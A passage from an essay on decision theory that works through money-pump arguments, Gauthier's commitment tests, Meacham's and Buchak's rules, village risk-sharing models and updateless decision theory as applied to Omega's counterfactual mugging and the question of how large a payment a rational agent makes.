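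The dealer's two swaps are a money pump, a series of trades that are each attractive when offered but together are certain to leave a person worse off. Gustafsson (2022) uses such arguments in *Money-Pump Arguments* to defend all the axioms of expected utility theory, including independence. These arguments rely on the assumption that only the parts of a decision tree you can still reach affect which options are rational now. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on an online forum, objects that this assumption leaves out agents who remember their plans and stick to them.

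The reply is right that a resolute chooser loses nothing to the dealer, but Gustafsson devotes a section of the book to arguing against resolute choice. It is hard to say what the resolute chooser wants while turning down the £2,400. If it still prefers the money, it is acting against its own preference. If it has come to prefer the gamble because of the risk it escaped, it no longer needs resolve, and its position is the same as Machina's. For an agent facing Omega after tails, the $100 is plainly worth keeping, so paying would take resolve or some other reason to act as planned.

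### Gauthier's two tests

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier approached the problem through agreements between people, comparing two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does what will serve it best from now on. A constrained maximiser keeps to a fair cooperative arrangement, even when it could gain by cheating, provided it expects others to do the same. People who can tell the two apart will cooperate only with constrained maximisers. According to McClennen's summary of the book in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, Gauthier concluded that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to cooperate in this way.

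Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, illustrates this with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better if they harvested together, but the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by returning the other's help. If the neighbour foresees this, each will harvest alone. To get help, the first farmer must be able to make a sincere promise to help in return, which requires believing that keeping it will be rational.

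In earlier work, Gauthier had proposed that you should carry out a commitment if it was rational to make given what you knew then, and you have since met only circumstances you foresaw. He used this test in 1984 to argue that deterrence can be rational, even when carrying out the threat would harm whoever made it. Under this test, someone who had planned to pay Omega would pay after tails, however large the demand, as long as the plan had a positive expected value.

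The 1994 paper replaces it with a stricter rule, under which you should honour a commitment only if you expect honouring it to leave you better off than if you had made no commitment. The commitment need not have been the best one you could have made. If you promise $100 for something worth $100 to you, and then learn that the seller would have taken $50, you should still pay.

Gauthier applies the test to the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka devised in 1983. A rich donor will give you $1 million at midnight if at that moment you intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. By morning you have the money, and drinking brings you nothing more. Gauthier thinks you should drink, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. By the same test, you should not drink a toxin that would do you more harm than the money does you good, and knowing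 this, you could not have formed the intention to drink it.

The answer changes when a commitment can turn out badly through bad luck. In Gauthier's example, a neighbour will help you only if you promise unconditionally to help in return. If the neighbour doesn't help, your life goes as well as 5 on some scale. If you both help, you get 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Making the promise and always keeping it has an expected value of

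0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4,

which is better than 5. But suppose you turn out to be unlucky. Keeping the promise would leave you with 0, and if you had made no promise you would have had 5. Under the 1994 test you should break it.

You know this in advance, so the only promise you can sincerely make is to help if you are lucky. Your neighbour would expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 from that promise and can get 9 by staying at home, so your neighbour stays at home. You end up with 5, although a policy worth 6.4 was available.

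The revised test therefore lets an agent drop a plan that has left it worse off than having no plan, so the agent refuses Omega at any stakes. Suppose the agent owns W and Omega asks for d after tails. The agent would have W − d if it paid, and W if it had never made the commitment. Since W − d is less than W for every positive d, the agent refuses to pay even one cent, even if the reward after heads were $10 million. Omega predicts this and pays nothing after heads. The self who sees tails always vetoes the deal, as it would in a bargain where refusing is the disagreement point.

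Gauthier prefers this test because losing tells the agent something new. The agent made the commitment because it believed this would make its life go best, and it now knows that the belief was mistaken. A defender of the earlier test could reply that the agent believed only that the bet was worth making, not that it would win, and losing does not show that belief to be false. The disagreement is the same as the one between updateful and updateless agents.

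### When a policy can justify a loss

Gauthier found the revised test too restrictive when applied to each commitment separately. A firm may have a policy of cutting its prices whenever competitors do. A particular cut may cost the firm more than it gains, but the firm may still be better off than if it had never had the policy. If so, keeping to the policy passes the test.

The same reasoning can justify paying Omega if the game is one of many. Suppose you have a policy of paying, and Omega has already given you $10,000 after an earlier toss. Paying $100 now still leaves you $9,900 better off than you would have been without the policy. If Omega asks for $20,000 instead, paying is justified only if you expect to gain at least another $10,000 from the policy later.

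The largest acceptable payment is therefore what the policy has already brought you, plus what you expect it to bring. So the size of a demand matters here, although it did not for a single commitment. Gauthier's example is an "apocalyptic threat", which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. The chance of having to carry it out may be small enough to make the threat look worthwhile. But if the threat failed, carrying it out would harm the person more than a general policy of making threats could ever benefit them. A rational person would not carry it out, and so could not sincerely make it.

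This is close to the kind of limit that topynate wanted, and it comes with a way to find where the limit lies. The limit applies to demands that are large compared with the rest of the agent's dealings, so if all the demands and rewards in those dealings grew a thousandfold, the limit would too. It also gives no reason to pay in Nesov's case as he described it, where the agent has won nothing before and Omega will never come back.

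Gauthier accepted that, under this limit, you would be unable to make a threat that would ruin you if it failed, even when it might be the one thing that could save you from a serious misfortune. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2022) raises this kind of objection. It judges Gauthier's 1984 and 1994 theories by his own standard, that the correct theory is the one that would best advance an agent's aim if the agent obeyed it, and finds problems with both.

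### Acting as you would have bound yourself to act

All of these proposals rely on a plan or policy that the agent already has. Meacham removed this requirement in 2010, while arguing against a common defence of standard decision theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had described cases in which standard theory leads agents to disaster only because they cannot bind themselves, and had concluded that the theory was not at fault.

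In a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" (2004), Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, and each piece is worth its share of that, but she loses 10 units if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking any single piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself in advance, she would stop after some finite number.

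Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, with extra options. Her doing well in that problem would not excuse a theory that leads her to disaster in the original one. The same objection applies to anyone who says you should have precommitted in Omega's game but has no advice for people who could not.

Meacham proposes a rule under which agents do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do. Let a strategy s assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Its cohesive expected utility is

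CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w. Here ic(w : s) is the initial probability of w if the agent follows s, and iu(w) is the initial utility of w. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act that this strategy assigns to its present situation.

Unlike Gauthier's and McClennen's proposals, this requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, so it covers people who first hear of Omega after the coin has landed. If ic(w : s) is the probability of w conditional on following s, the strategy of paying has the higher total in Nesov's case, so the agent pays. On a causal reading, the answer may differ if Omega made its prediction before anything about the agent could influence it.

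The rule is very close to UDT, and it also pays at any scale. Multiplying every utility by a million multiplies every total by a million, so the same strategy still has the highest total. It also doesn't matter how badly things have gone for the self who has to act, because the rule uses the probabilities from before that self learned anything.

Several people asked Meacham why anyone should act on initial probabilities instead of current ones. Meacham answers that they beg the question if they assume that acting reasonably means maximising expected utility by current probabilities. A harder problem is deciding which probabilities count as initial. Taking them to be the first ones the agent ever had seems arbitrary. Meacham prefers the probabilities the agent ought to have if it had no evidence, and also mentions those of an ideal person in the agent's situation.

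Meacham admits that the rule has odd results of its own. In one example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy would be to go and not drink, so the rule tells her to go, even though she will probably drink once she is there. A precommitment to pay an enormous sum raises a similar worry if the agent doubts that it would pay.

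### Giving more weight to the worse branch

Gauthier wrote in a footnote that he was no longer sure that maximising expected utility was the only rational way to deal with risk. The best-developed alternative in philosophy is Lara Buchak's. *Risk and Tradeoffs*, which draws on her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, starts from two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory must assign concave utility to both of them, which is wrong for Bob.

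Buchak gives Bob a risk function r, which turns the probability of doing better into a weight. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as the probability rises. For a gamble that gives a worse outcome x₁ or, with probability p, a better outcome x₂, the risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

The agent starts with the utility of the worst possible outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by the weight r(p). If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and Bob's utility equals his dollars, the coin toss is worth 0 + ¼ × 100 = $25 to him.

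With more than two outcomes, the agent ranks them from worst to best and adds each step up, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that far. Suppose a gamble pays $1 with probability ½, and $2 or $4 with probability ¼ each. Its expected value is $2. With r(p) = p², it is worth

1 + ¼ × (2 − 1) + 1/16 × (4 − 2) = $1.375.

Now apply this to a deal on a fair coin that costs the agent L units of utility after tails and gains it G units after heads. With r(p) = p², the deal is better than nothing when

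−L + ¼(G + L) > 0, or G > 3L.

An expected-utility maximiser accepts when G > L. Buchak's agent therefore requires three times as much gain for each unit it risks, whatever the size of the deal. It will risk losing 1 for a chance to gain 4, and risk losing a million for a chance to gain four million. In Nesov's case, with utility equal to dollars, it would favour the policy of paying, because the reward is 100 times the cost.

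A more cautious agent requires a larger gain relative to the loss. If r(p) = p³, the gain must be more than seven times the loss. Only an agent who gives the better outcome zero weight, and so considers only the worst case, rejects every such deal. The condition always depends on the ratio of G to L, so it sets no limit in sense (a), where both grow by the same factor.

The economist Matthew Rabin showed that if a person with concave utility would refuse a coin toss to lose $100 or win $110 at any level of wealth, expected utility theory implies that they would also refuse one that risks $1,000, however large the prize. Buchak's agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars also refuses the small bet, but would risk $1,000 to win $3,001. Unlike concave utility, risk weighting can thus explain why someone turns down modest bets without implying that they would refuse all large ones.

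An agent can have both a risk function and concave utility. Suppose its utility is the logarithm of its wealth W, and that Omega asks for d after tails and gives r times d after heads, r here being the reward per dollar demanded. With the p² weighting, paying is the better policy when

(1 + rd/W)(1 − d/W)³ > 1.

| Reward per dollar demanded | Limit with logarithmic utility alone | Limit with the p² weighting as well |
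|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of wealth | no payment |
| 10 | 90% of wealth | about 42% of wealth |
| 100 | 99% of wealth | about 77% of wealth |

The weighting makes the limit much tighter, especially at poor odds, but there is a limit on size only because the logarithm provides one.

On a fair coin, the p² weighting gives the worse branch a weight of ¾, no matter how much worse it is, and the better branch ¼. In a Nash bargain, by contrast, a party's weight falls as its gain grows. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that in Buchak's theory a lottery is never worth more than its best prize, so the theory cannot explain Diamond's preference for tossing a coin out of fairness.

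The weighting also applies only before the toss. After tails, an updateful agent with Buchak's preferences still keeps its money. To pay, it needs McClennen's resolve or a rule like Meacham's that uses risk-weighted utility instead of expected utility. Its preferences violate independence, so it can have trouble keeping to plans even in problems without Omega. Buchak has argued that either foresight or resolve can make such an agent's choices over time rational, while the philosopher Rachael Briggs denies that foresight is enough.

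Risk weighting also gives little protection against very rare disasters. In Bomb*, the p² weighting gives burning to death a weight of 1 − (1 − 10⁻²⁴)², or about 2 in 10²⁴, twice its probability. The agent still favours the policy of taking the left-hand box unless burning to death is at least 5 × 10²³ times as bad as hours of cleaning. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, an agent that had adopted the policy would drop it on seeing the bomb.

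## Insurance without enforcement as a repeated game, 1988 to 2002

Gauthier holds that a policy can justify a losing payment if the agent has gained enough from the policy, or still expects to. Economists have worked out a similar limit for people who insure each other with no court to enforce the agreement. In a farming village, a household with a good harvest may give grain to a neighbour whose crop has failed, because it expects help when its own crop fails. It will keep the grain if it would lose more by giving than it expects to gain from future help.

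Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, studied this problem for a firm and a worker. The worker dislikes risk and the firm does not mind it, so the firm can offer a steady wage while the market wage varies. But either side can walk away at any time. The worker is tempted to leave when the market wage is high, and the firm is tempted to replace the worker when it is low. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity Without Commitment*, applied the same idea to two self-interested households with separate, uncertain incomes.

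### The condition for paying

Suppose one household has a good year, with income y, and owes its neighbour t under the arrangement. It can pay t, or it can keep all of y and get no help from then on.

How much it cares about later years depends on its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of utility next year. All later years together count for

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

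times one average year. With δ = 0.9, the future is worth nine average years. The factor can reflect impatience, or the chance that the arrangement will still exist next year.

Let V be the household's average yearly utility inside the arrangement and A its average when it has to manage alone. In a form equivalent to one that Genicot and Ray (2003) use in *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, the household pays only if

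u(y) − u(y − t) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (V − A).

The left-hand side is the utility it loses by paying today, and the right-hand side is the discounted value of staying in. Permanent exclusion is the natural threat to assume when asking how much insurance is possible. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) shows that no arrangement two people can sustain leaves either of them worse off than being alone, so no other credible threat would support larger payments.

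### Why large transfers fail first

Kocherlakota mentions a simple case in which equal sharing fails. In each period, a fair coin decides which of two people gets a whole pie and which gets nothing. Utility is the square root of the share a person eats, and δ is 0.5, so all future periods together count as much as one average period. The table shows whether the payment condition holds for transfers of different sizes.

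| Share the lucky person gives away | Utility lost today | Value of staying in | Does the lucky person pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.18 | Yes |
| 36% | 0.20 | 0.20 | Just |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.21 | No |

The lucky person loses little by giving up the first slices, and they help someone with nothing a lot. Each further slice is a larger loss and helps less. Raising the share given up from 36% to 50% increases the loss today by 0.09 but the value of staying in by only 0.01.

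The two people therefore settle for partial insurance, in which the lucky one gives up 36%. This gives each of them an average utility of 0.70 per period, compared with 0.71 under equal sharing and 0.50 with no sharing. If δ were above about 0.59, they could share equally.

The same thing happens when one household's good years are unusually good. Sharing equally then requires a large payment, which the household could keep by refusing. Karaivanov (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment*, finds that an insurer can fully protect a customer who is free to leave only if the customer's high income is not too far above the average. Karaivanov's remedy is to collect part of the premium before anyone knows the customer's income, so that a customer who later refuses to pay the rest loses the deposit.

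*Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment* (Charness and Genicot, 2008) tested the condition in a laboratory. The experimenters put people in pairs and, in every round, gave a bonus to one randomly chosen member of each pair. Either member could then give money to the other. After each round the pair had an 80% or 90% chance of staying together, which acts as a discount factor. The experimenters paid people for only one randomly chosen round, so nobody could even out their luck by adding up winnings across rounds.

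Average transfers were twice as high when the chance of the game continuing was 90%. More risk-averse people also gave more. Generosity alone would not obviously produce either pattern, though it may explain some of the giving. Pairs with unequal fixed incomes shared less, although the theory predicted they would share more.

### Gifts that work like loans

In Coate and Ravallion's model, the same pair of incomes always leads to the same gift, whatever happened in earlier years. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, show that households can do better if they keep track of who helped whom.

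Each combination of incomes has a range of terms that both households would accept rather than walk away. Each year they keep last year's terms if these are still in the range, and otherwise move to the nearest end of it. Wages in Thomas and Worrall's model follow the same rule. The wage stays the same until the worker would leave or the firm would find someone cheaper, and then it changes by the smallest amount that prevents this.

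In one of Ligon and colleagues' examples, two households with logarithmic utility normally have equal incomes, and each has a 10% chance in any year of losing half of its income. The best arrangement depends on the discount factor:

- Below 0.855, they cannot insure each other at all.
- Between 0.855 and 0.965, they have partial insurance.
- Above 0.965, they can reach full insurance.

Partial insurance resembles a loan. The first household to suffer a loss gets less help than full insurance would provide and repays it gradually in later years. When one household alone suffers a new loss, a new debt replaces the old one. The prospect of repayment gives the lucky household an extra reason to help. If the households could only make gifts, then with the same incomes they could sustain no insurance at discount factors below about 0.92.

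### Evidence from three Indian villages

The economist Robert Townsend had found that households in Indian villages shared a good deal of risk, but that a household's consumption still depended partly on its own income. Ligon and colleagues asked whether the payment condition could explain this dependence. They used survey data from Aurepalle, Shirapur and Kanzara, three villages in southern India, and kept the households with complete records for six years. They measured consumption as spending on food and clothing, adjusted for household size.

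They compared their own model, in which past help matters, with three others. In one, each household lives on its own income. In another, the village insures everyone fully. The third is Coate and Ravallion's model of gifts without memory. Starting from each household's consumption in the first year, they used incomes to predict its consumption in later years. They chose the discount factor, the degree of risk aversion and a direct penalty for refusing, such as social disgrace, that best fit the data. The table gives the correlation between the logarithms of predicted and actual consumption.

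| Village | Households | Own income only | Full insurance | Gifts without memory | Gifts with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurepalle | 34 | 0.659 | 0.600 | 0.731 | 0.734 |
| Shirapur | 36 | 0.491 | 0.574 | 0.590 | 0.616 |
| Kanzara | 36 | 0.592 | 0.685 | 0.745 | 0.756 |

The model with memory does best in every village. Its lead over the full-insurance model is clear in Aurepalle and smaller elsewhere, and its lead over the model of gifts without memory is slight. It also has more adjustable parameters than the others.

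A second test measured how consumption responds to changes in income. When a household's share of village income changed, its share of village consumption changed by 28% as much in Aurepalle, 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara. When Ligon and colleagues fitted their model to these changes, it predicted about 12.5%, 12.5% and 13%. They describe these predictions as very much in line with the data. That is true of Shirapur and Kanzara, but in Aurepalle the model predicts less than half the actual response.

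Fitting the model to changes in consumption made it predict more inequality than there was. Fitting it to levels of consumption instead made its prediction of inequality more accurate, but the model then predicted almost no response to changes in income. No single set of parameter values matched both the inequality and the response to income.

The two fits also imply different reasons for paying. The fit to levels requires a direct penalty worth 12% to 21% of consumption. The fit to changes requires almost no penalty, with discount factors between 0.85 and 0.95, so in that fit households pay almost entirely to keep their insurance.

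Ligon and colleagues left saving out of the test because it would have required too much computation, although recorded income was between 1.2 and 2.9 times consumption. A household with savings can manage better alone, so the threat of exclusion may be weaker than it is in the model.

### A mugging with a fresh coin each time

These economists' condition applies directly if Omega repeats the game, though none of them wrote about Omega. Suppose it plays Nesov's game repeatedly with the same agent, for the usual $100 and $10,000, and tosses a new coin each round. If the agent ever refuses to pay, Omega makes no more offers.

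Let the agent's utility be linear in money and its discount factor 0.9. An agent that pays gains $4,950 in an average round, so the future of the game is worth

9 × $4,950 = $44,550.

An agent that has just seen tails will therefore pay $100 to keep playing. It accepts that this round's $10,000 is gone and pays for the sake of future rounds, so it doesn't need to be updateless. It would pay even if the chance of another round were only 2% each time.

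Suppose that Omega makes one unusually large demand and then goes back to asking for $100. The agent pays if the demand is at most $44,550. If Omega asks for $50,000, the agent refuses, even if Omega would have paid $5 million had this coin landed heads. The payment condition excludes the $5 million because the coin didn't land heads. An agent choosing its policy before the toss would count that money and agree to pay.

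The limit rises with how much the agent cares about the future, from $19,800 at a discount factor of 0.8 to $490,050 at 0.99. It also depends on how long Omega stays away after a refusal. If Omega stayed away for only five rounds, the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would pay at most about $18,200.

Scaling up every round together makes no difference. If Omega always asks for $100,000 and offers $10 million, the future is worth $44.55 million, and the agent compares two numbers that are both a thousand times larger. In general, if Omega always asks for d and offers r times d, the agent pays when

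d ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × ½(r − 1)d.

Because d cancels, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 pays if the reward is at least 1.22 times the demand, however large both are. The limit therefore applies only to a demand that is large compared with the rest of the game.

Gauthier's limit on policies has the same feature, but Gauthier also counts what the policy has already brought the agent. In the repeated game, past winnings give an agent no reason to pay, because an agent that won $10,000 in an earlier round keeps that money whether or not it pays now.

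Karaivanov's prepayment would help here too. If Omega took a deposit of $5,450 towards the $50,000 before the toss and returned it after heads, the agent would owe only another $44,550 after tails, and would pay it. But this would not work in Nesov's original case, where Omega appears only after the toss.

In this version, the agent keeps paying to protect its reputation, so Omega's ability to predict hardly matters. Someone who remembered refusals and paid $10,000 after heads to anyone who had never refused would give the agent the same reason to pay after tails.

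### Risk aversion works the other way

Village insurance steadies income by moving money from good years to bad ones. Kocherlakota shows that greater risk aversion makes equal sharing easier to sustain, because villagers have more to lose by managing alone. Omega's game instead makes the agent's income more uncertain, because it takes money after tails and adds money after heads.

Suppose the agent has logarithmic utility, earns $50,000 in every round and spends all its money by the end of the round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest single demand it will pay is about $27,800, compared with $44,550 under linear utility. Losing over half of the round's income hurts more than it would under linear utility, and the $10,000 prizes add less utility. Risk aversion thus lowers the limit in the mugging, although it makes larger transfers possible in a village.

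### Can successive selves cooperate?

So far the agent has been a single party who pays in one round and collects in another. If the person in each round is a separate self who cares only about that round, that self has no reason to pay. A household that helps its neighbour can get help back, but a later self cannot help an earlier one. Successive selves therefore cooperate only if each cares about those that follow, and the discount factor measures how much it cares.

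It also needs trust. If the agent expects to refuse the next time the coin lands tails, Omega can predict this and will pay nothing after heads. Future rounds are then worth nothing to the agent, so it may as well refuse now. Expecting to refuse can thus lead the agent to refuse. Bell, Gersbach and Haller (2024) similarly find in *Mutual Insurance in the Village and Beyond* that a village with no mutual insurance is always a possible outcome. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has explained willpower in a similar way. Someone who gives in to temptation today has less reason to believe they will resist tomorrow, and so has less to gain from resisting today.

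Omega's threat is credible because Omega carries it out. A threat is weaker when the only penalty for a lapse is that later selves stop cooperating too. Those selves would all do better to forgive the lapse and start again, and a self who foresees this has less to fear from lapsing.

Genicot and Ray study the corresponding problem in villages, where several households may leave together and insure each other. They find that this limits how large a stable group can be. In *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, Bold sees a basic inconsistency in earlier models, which assume that a whole group can coordinate on an arrangement but that the people who break away from it cannot. Today's self and all later selves can likewise drop an old plan together and agree on a new one.

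### When the coin never lands again

A one-off mugging has no later rounds, so staying in is worth nothing, and a self-interested agent will not pay even one cent after tails, whatever its discount factor.

Repetition does not help if every demand depends on the same toss, as in the case that Demski discussed in 2024. If the coin landed tails, it stays tails in every later round. If Omega asks for $100 each time, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would lose another $900 in present value by continuing to pay. Refusing once would end the demands, so the threat to make no more offers becomes a reason to refuse. The self who would have received the money is in the other branch, and the paying agent will not receive it in any later round. States that agree to share the gains from advanced AI could face a similar problem if the winner never needed the others again.

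Ligon and colleagues' model assumes that any combination of incomes can follow any other, so even the richest household may need help next year. This rules out a household that knows its harvests will always be good. An agent facing repeated demands based on a single coin toss is like such a household deciding whether to give anything to its neighbour.

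## Updateless decision theory and the case for paying at any stakes, from 2009

Under updateless decision theory, an agent pays even if it will never meet Omega again and so can't earn anything back. It pays because it evaluates its whole policy using the probabilities it had before the coin toss.

Wei Dai published updateless decision theory on 13 August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent is a program, S, that receives a string X containing all its memories and observations and returns a string Y. The world is a larger program that runs S. When the agent chooses what S returns for X, it also settles everything else that depends on that output, including Omega's prediction. An agent that does not know which program its world is can care about several candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on. It works out how each candidate would run for each possible Y, then returns the Y with the highest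 expected utility.

Dai writes the counterfactual mugging as a program of a few lines, in which the agent starts with $100. An agent that pays has nothing left in the paying branch and $10,100 in the receiving branch, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 in both. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) explains that the two universes have equal weight by assumption, so finding out which one you are in changes nothing.

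An updateless agent still uses what it observes. In another of Dai's examples, an agent watches somebody draw balls from an urn of five red and five white balls, and before each draw it states the probability of red. A logarithmic rule scores its answers. The policy with the best average score starts at 1/2, moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red, and to 3/8 if the second is red too. Bayesian updating gives the same numbers. The two approaches differ only when an act in one branch affects what happens in another.

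McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for a revised version that chooses the agent's responses to all inputs together. If f is a rule that assigns an output to every input, its score is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent can do this calculation before any input arrives. Afterwards it only has to look up what the best rule prescribes.

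### Why the scale drops out

Like Meacham's rule, UDT does not depend on the stakes in sense (a), because multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not change how it ranks policies.

In a version of the counterfactual mugging on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, the fate of the world is at stake. Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and it lands heads. If you now choose H, Omega will build a friendly artificial intelligence, and if you choose T, it will destroy the world. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have destroyed the world if it predicted that you would choose H after heads, and built the friendly AI if it predicted T. The policy of choosing T leads to the friendly AI with probability 0.999, so an updateless agent chooses T even though it knows the coin landed heads and its choice will destroy the world.

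Summing over branches, however, assumes that you care about each program independently of the others, which Dai's theory does not require. Dai notes that under this assumption, a probability for each program and a utility for each history can represent your preferences. In the general case, the theory assigns utility to the whole list of histories, ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩. If we treat the two sides of the coin as two programs, an agent's utility could be the average of its two payoffs minus a quarter of the gap between them. That gives the worse branch a weight of ¾, as Buchak's p² weighting does. The agent's utility could instead fall steeply whenever either branch drops below some floor, and then it would refuse ruinous demands at any reward.

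Both agents are updateless, since each picks a policy in advance and follows it. An updateless agent is committed to carrying out the best policy, and its utility function determines how large a sacrifice that policy can include.

### Counting caution twice

The main defence of the plain sum is that utility already includes caution. Suppose Nadia owns a house worth $300,000 and is indifferent between keeping things as they are and a coin toss that either takes the house or pays her $2 million. On the utility scale that decision theorists construct from such choices, losing the house and gaining $2 million are changes of equal size, say 100 units each. If gaining $3 million is worth 120 units to her, a deal that takes the house on tails and pays $3 million on heads is worth ½ × 120 − ½ × 100 = 10 units, and she should accept it.

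Now suppose she multiplies the loss by 1.5 because it falls entirely on one branch. The deal then comes out at −15, so she refuses it. But before the toss, the deal is a gamble between losing her house and winning $3 million, and she prefers that gamble to doing nothing. Weighting the loss more heavily therefore contradicts the choices used to set the numbers in the first place.

This defence works only for utility of that kind. *On The Independence Axiom*, posted in March 2026, distinguishes two things called utility. The first is a function that ranks outcomes by how much somebody likes them and carries no information about gambles. The second is derived from choices among gambles, and exists only if those choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, including independence. If Nadia's numbers measured how good each outcome would be for her, averaging them would need a separate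 argument, and giving more weight to a loss would not be double counting.

People who accept the second kind of utility can also reply that Nadia's choices show how she trades off her own prospects before a toss, but not what the self who loses the house owes to the self who would have had the $3 million. If possible selves are separate claimants, giving the loser extra weight is a matter of fairness between them, not of attitudes to risk.

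If this reply justifies refusing Omega's demand, it would seem to justify refusing a bookmaker's as well. But someone who bets on a horse and loses can't keep the stake on the ground that only a counterfactual self would have collected the winnings. Defenders of the claimant view have to rely on the fact that the bettor agreed to the bet, while the agent in Nesov's case agreed to nothing.

### Whether an updateless agent needs expected utility

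The usual argument that everyone should have the second kind of utility is that people who violate independence are vulnerable to money pumps. *On The Independence Axiom* traces the strongest form of this argument to a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. He proved that if an agent always carries out its plans, and its choice at each point depends only on what can still happen, then its preferences must satisfy independence.

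An agent that pays Omega after tails has given up the second condition. The post concludes that such an agent can violate independence without being exploitable, as McClennen's resolute chooser can, and that research on updateless decision theory is leading away from the axiom. One reader doubted this, arguing that paying Omega violates only a common-sense version of independence. The reader has a point, because an agent that ranks policies by expected utility satisfies the axiom in that ranking, even though its later acts look odd individually.

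However, Hammond's result leaves such an agent free to rank policies in some other way. Another reader went further, arguing that the arguments for expected utility require an agent's separate decisions to fit together, whereas a fully updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of policy. If so, the case for paying at any stakes depends on a form of preference that updateless agents have less reason to adopt than ordinary agents do. The double-counting defence still applies to anyone whose preferences have that form.

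### Trade between possible worlds

Dai had questioned the independence axiom before publishing UDT. In a post that was online by June 2009, Dai accepted that what you prefer in one possible world should not depend on what happens in another, given that only one of them is actual. But the axiom seems to fail when you are unsure where you are within a single world. In Dai's example, somebody copies you in your sleep, and both of you wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives A to the original and B to the copy. You don't know which vaccine works, and you want at least one of you to be immune, so you press C. How good vaccine A is for you therefore depends on which vaccine the other person gets.

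Nesov replied that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade with each other. Dai suggested that, if so, reflective agents in all possible worlds might strike a single bargain and adopt a compromise between their preferences, which need not involve maximising expected utility.

One commenter objected that worlds cannot trade, and that in the mugging you should keep your $100 because the game is over. Nesov answered with an example of two agents, A and B, only one of whom will ever exist, with equal chances. Nesov used letters for the amounts, but suppose that whichever agent exists can make either one unit of what it values or three units of what the other values. The expected amount of what each agent values is half a unit if each would serve itself, and one and a half units if each would serve the other.

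Another participant objected that A cannot produce anything of value to B in a world that has no B. Nesov replied that people do care about worlds they are absent from. Hardly anyone would accept a penny a day for life if, after their own death, everybody would be tortured forever. The participant came to accept the argument up to that point. But the reply shows only that an agent can care about such worlds, and an agent that does not has no reason to join the trade.

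Nesov thought an AI that had wiped out humanity to make paperclips might later restore it, as part of a trade with a friendly AI that people could have built instead. A user called orthonormal worried that human values would count for little among the vast number of other possible preferences. Nesov would weight each preference by the chance that an AI holding it could have been launched. A critic asked from what point in time those chances should be estimated, since one could go back to a time when humanity might never have evolved.

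In a trade, unlike a sum, each party has to gain. Nesov proposed that the global arrangement should be better for its members than anything a smaller group of them could arrange alone. Under that condition, a self who sees tails and cares only about its own branch does better alone, so the trade doesn't include paying the mugger at any price, but a self who values the other branch as much as its own always pays. Someone in the discussion asked for a rule that would pick out one compromise, and wondered whether it had to be obvious enough for agents to agree on it without talking. The thread did not produce such a rule, and later bargaining versions of UDT are attempts to supply one.

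### Reasons to pay after tails

In December 2019 Chris Leong asked on LessWrong why anyone who had made no commitment beforehand should pay. The standard answer is that payers do better on average. Leong called this circular, because the average includes the heads branch, and whether that branch should count is the point in dispute.

A defender of paying replied that the argument starts from how people use decision theory, not from the average. People work out how to decide in advance, while the coin could still land either way, to guide what they do later. The defender added that judging a decision theory by the standards of the moment of choice is also circular, since every theory would then be correct by its own standards. Leong answered that one can also imagine being mugged right now, with no time to prepare, and that defining decision theory as advance planning assumes the conclusion.

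The defender conceded that an agent may make no clear mistake by refusing a few muggings before learning better, and that how it treats any one of them depends on its prior. But it should not refuse forever. This position allows the agent to turn down one enormous demand, but it equally allows the agent to turn down a demand for $100.

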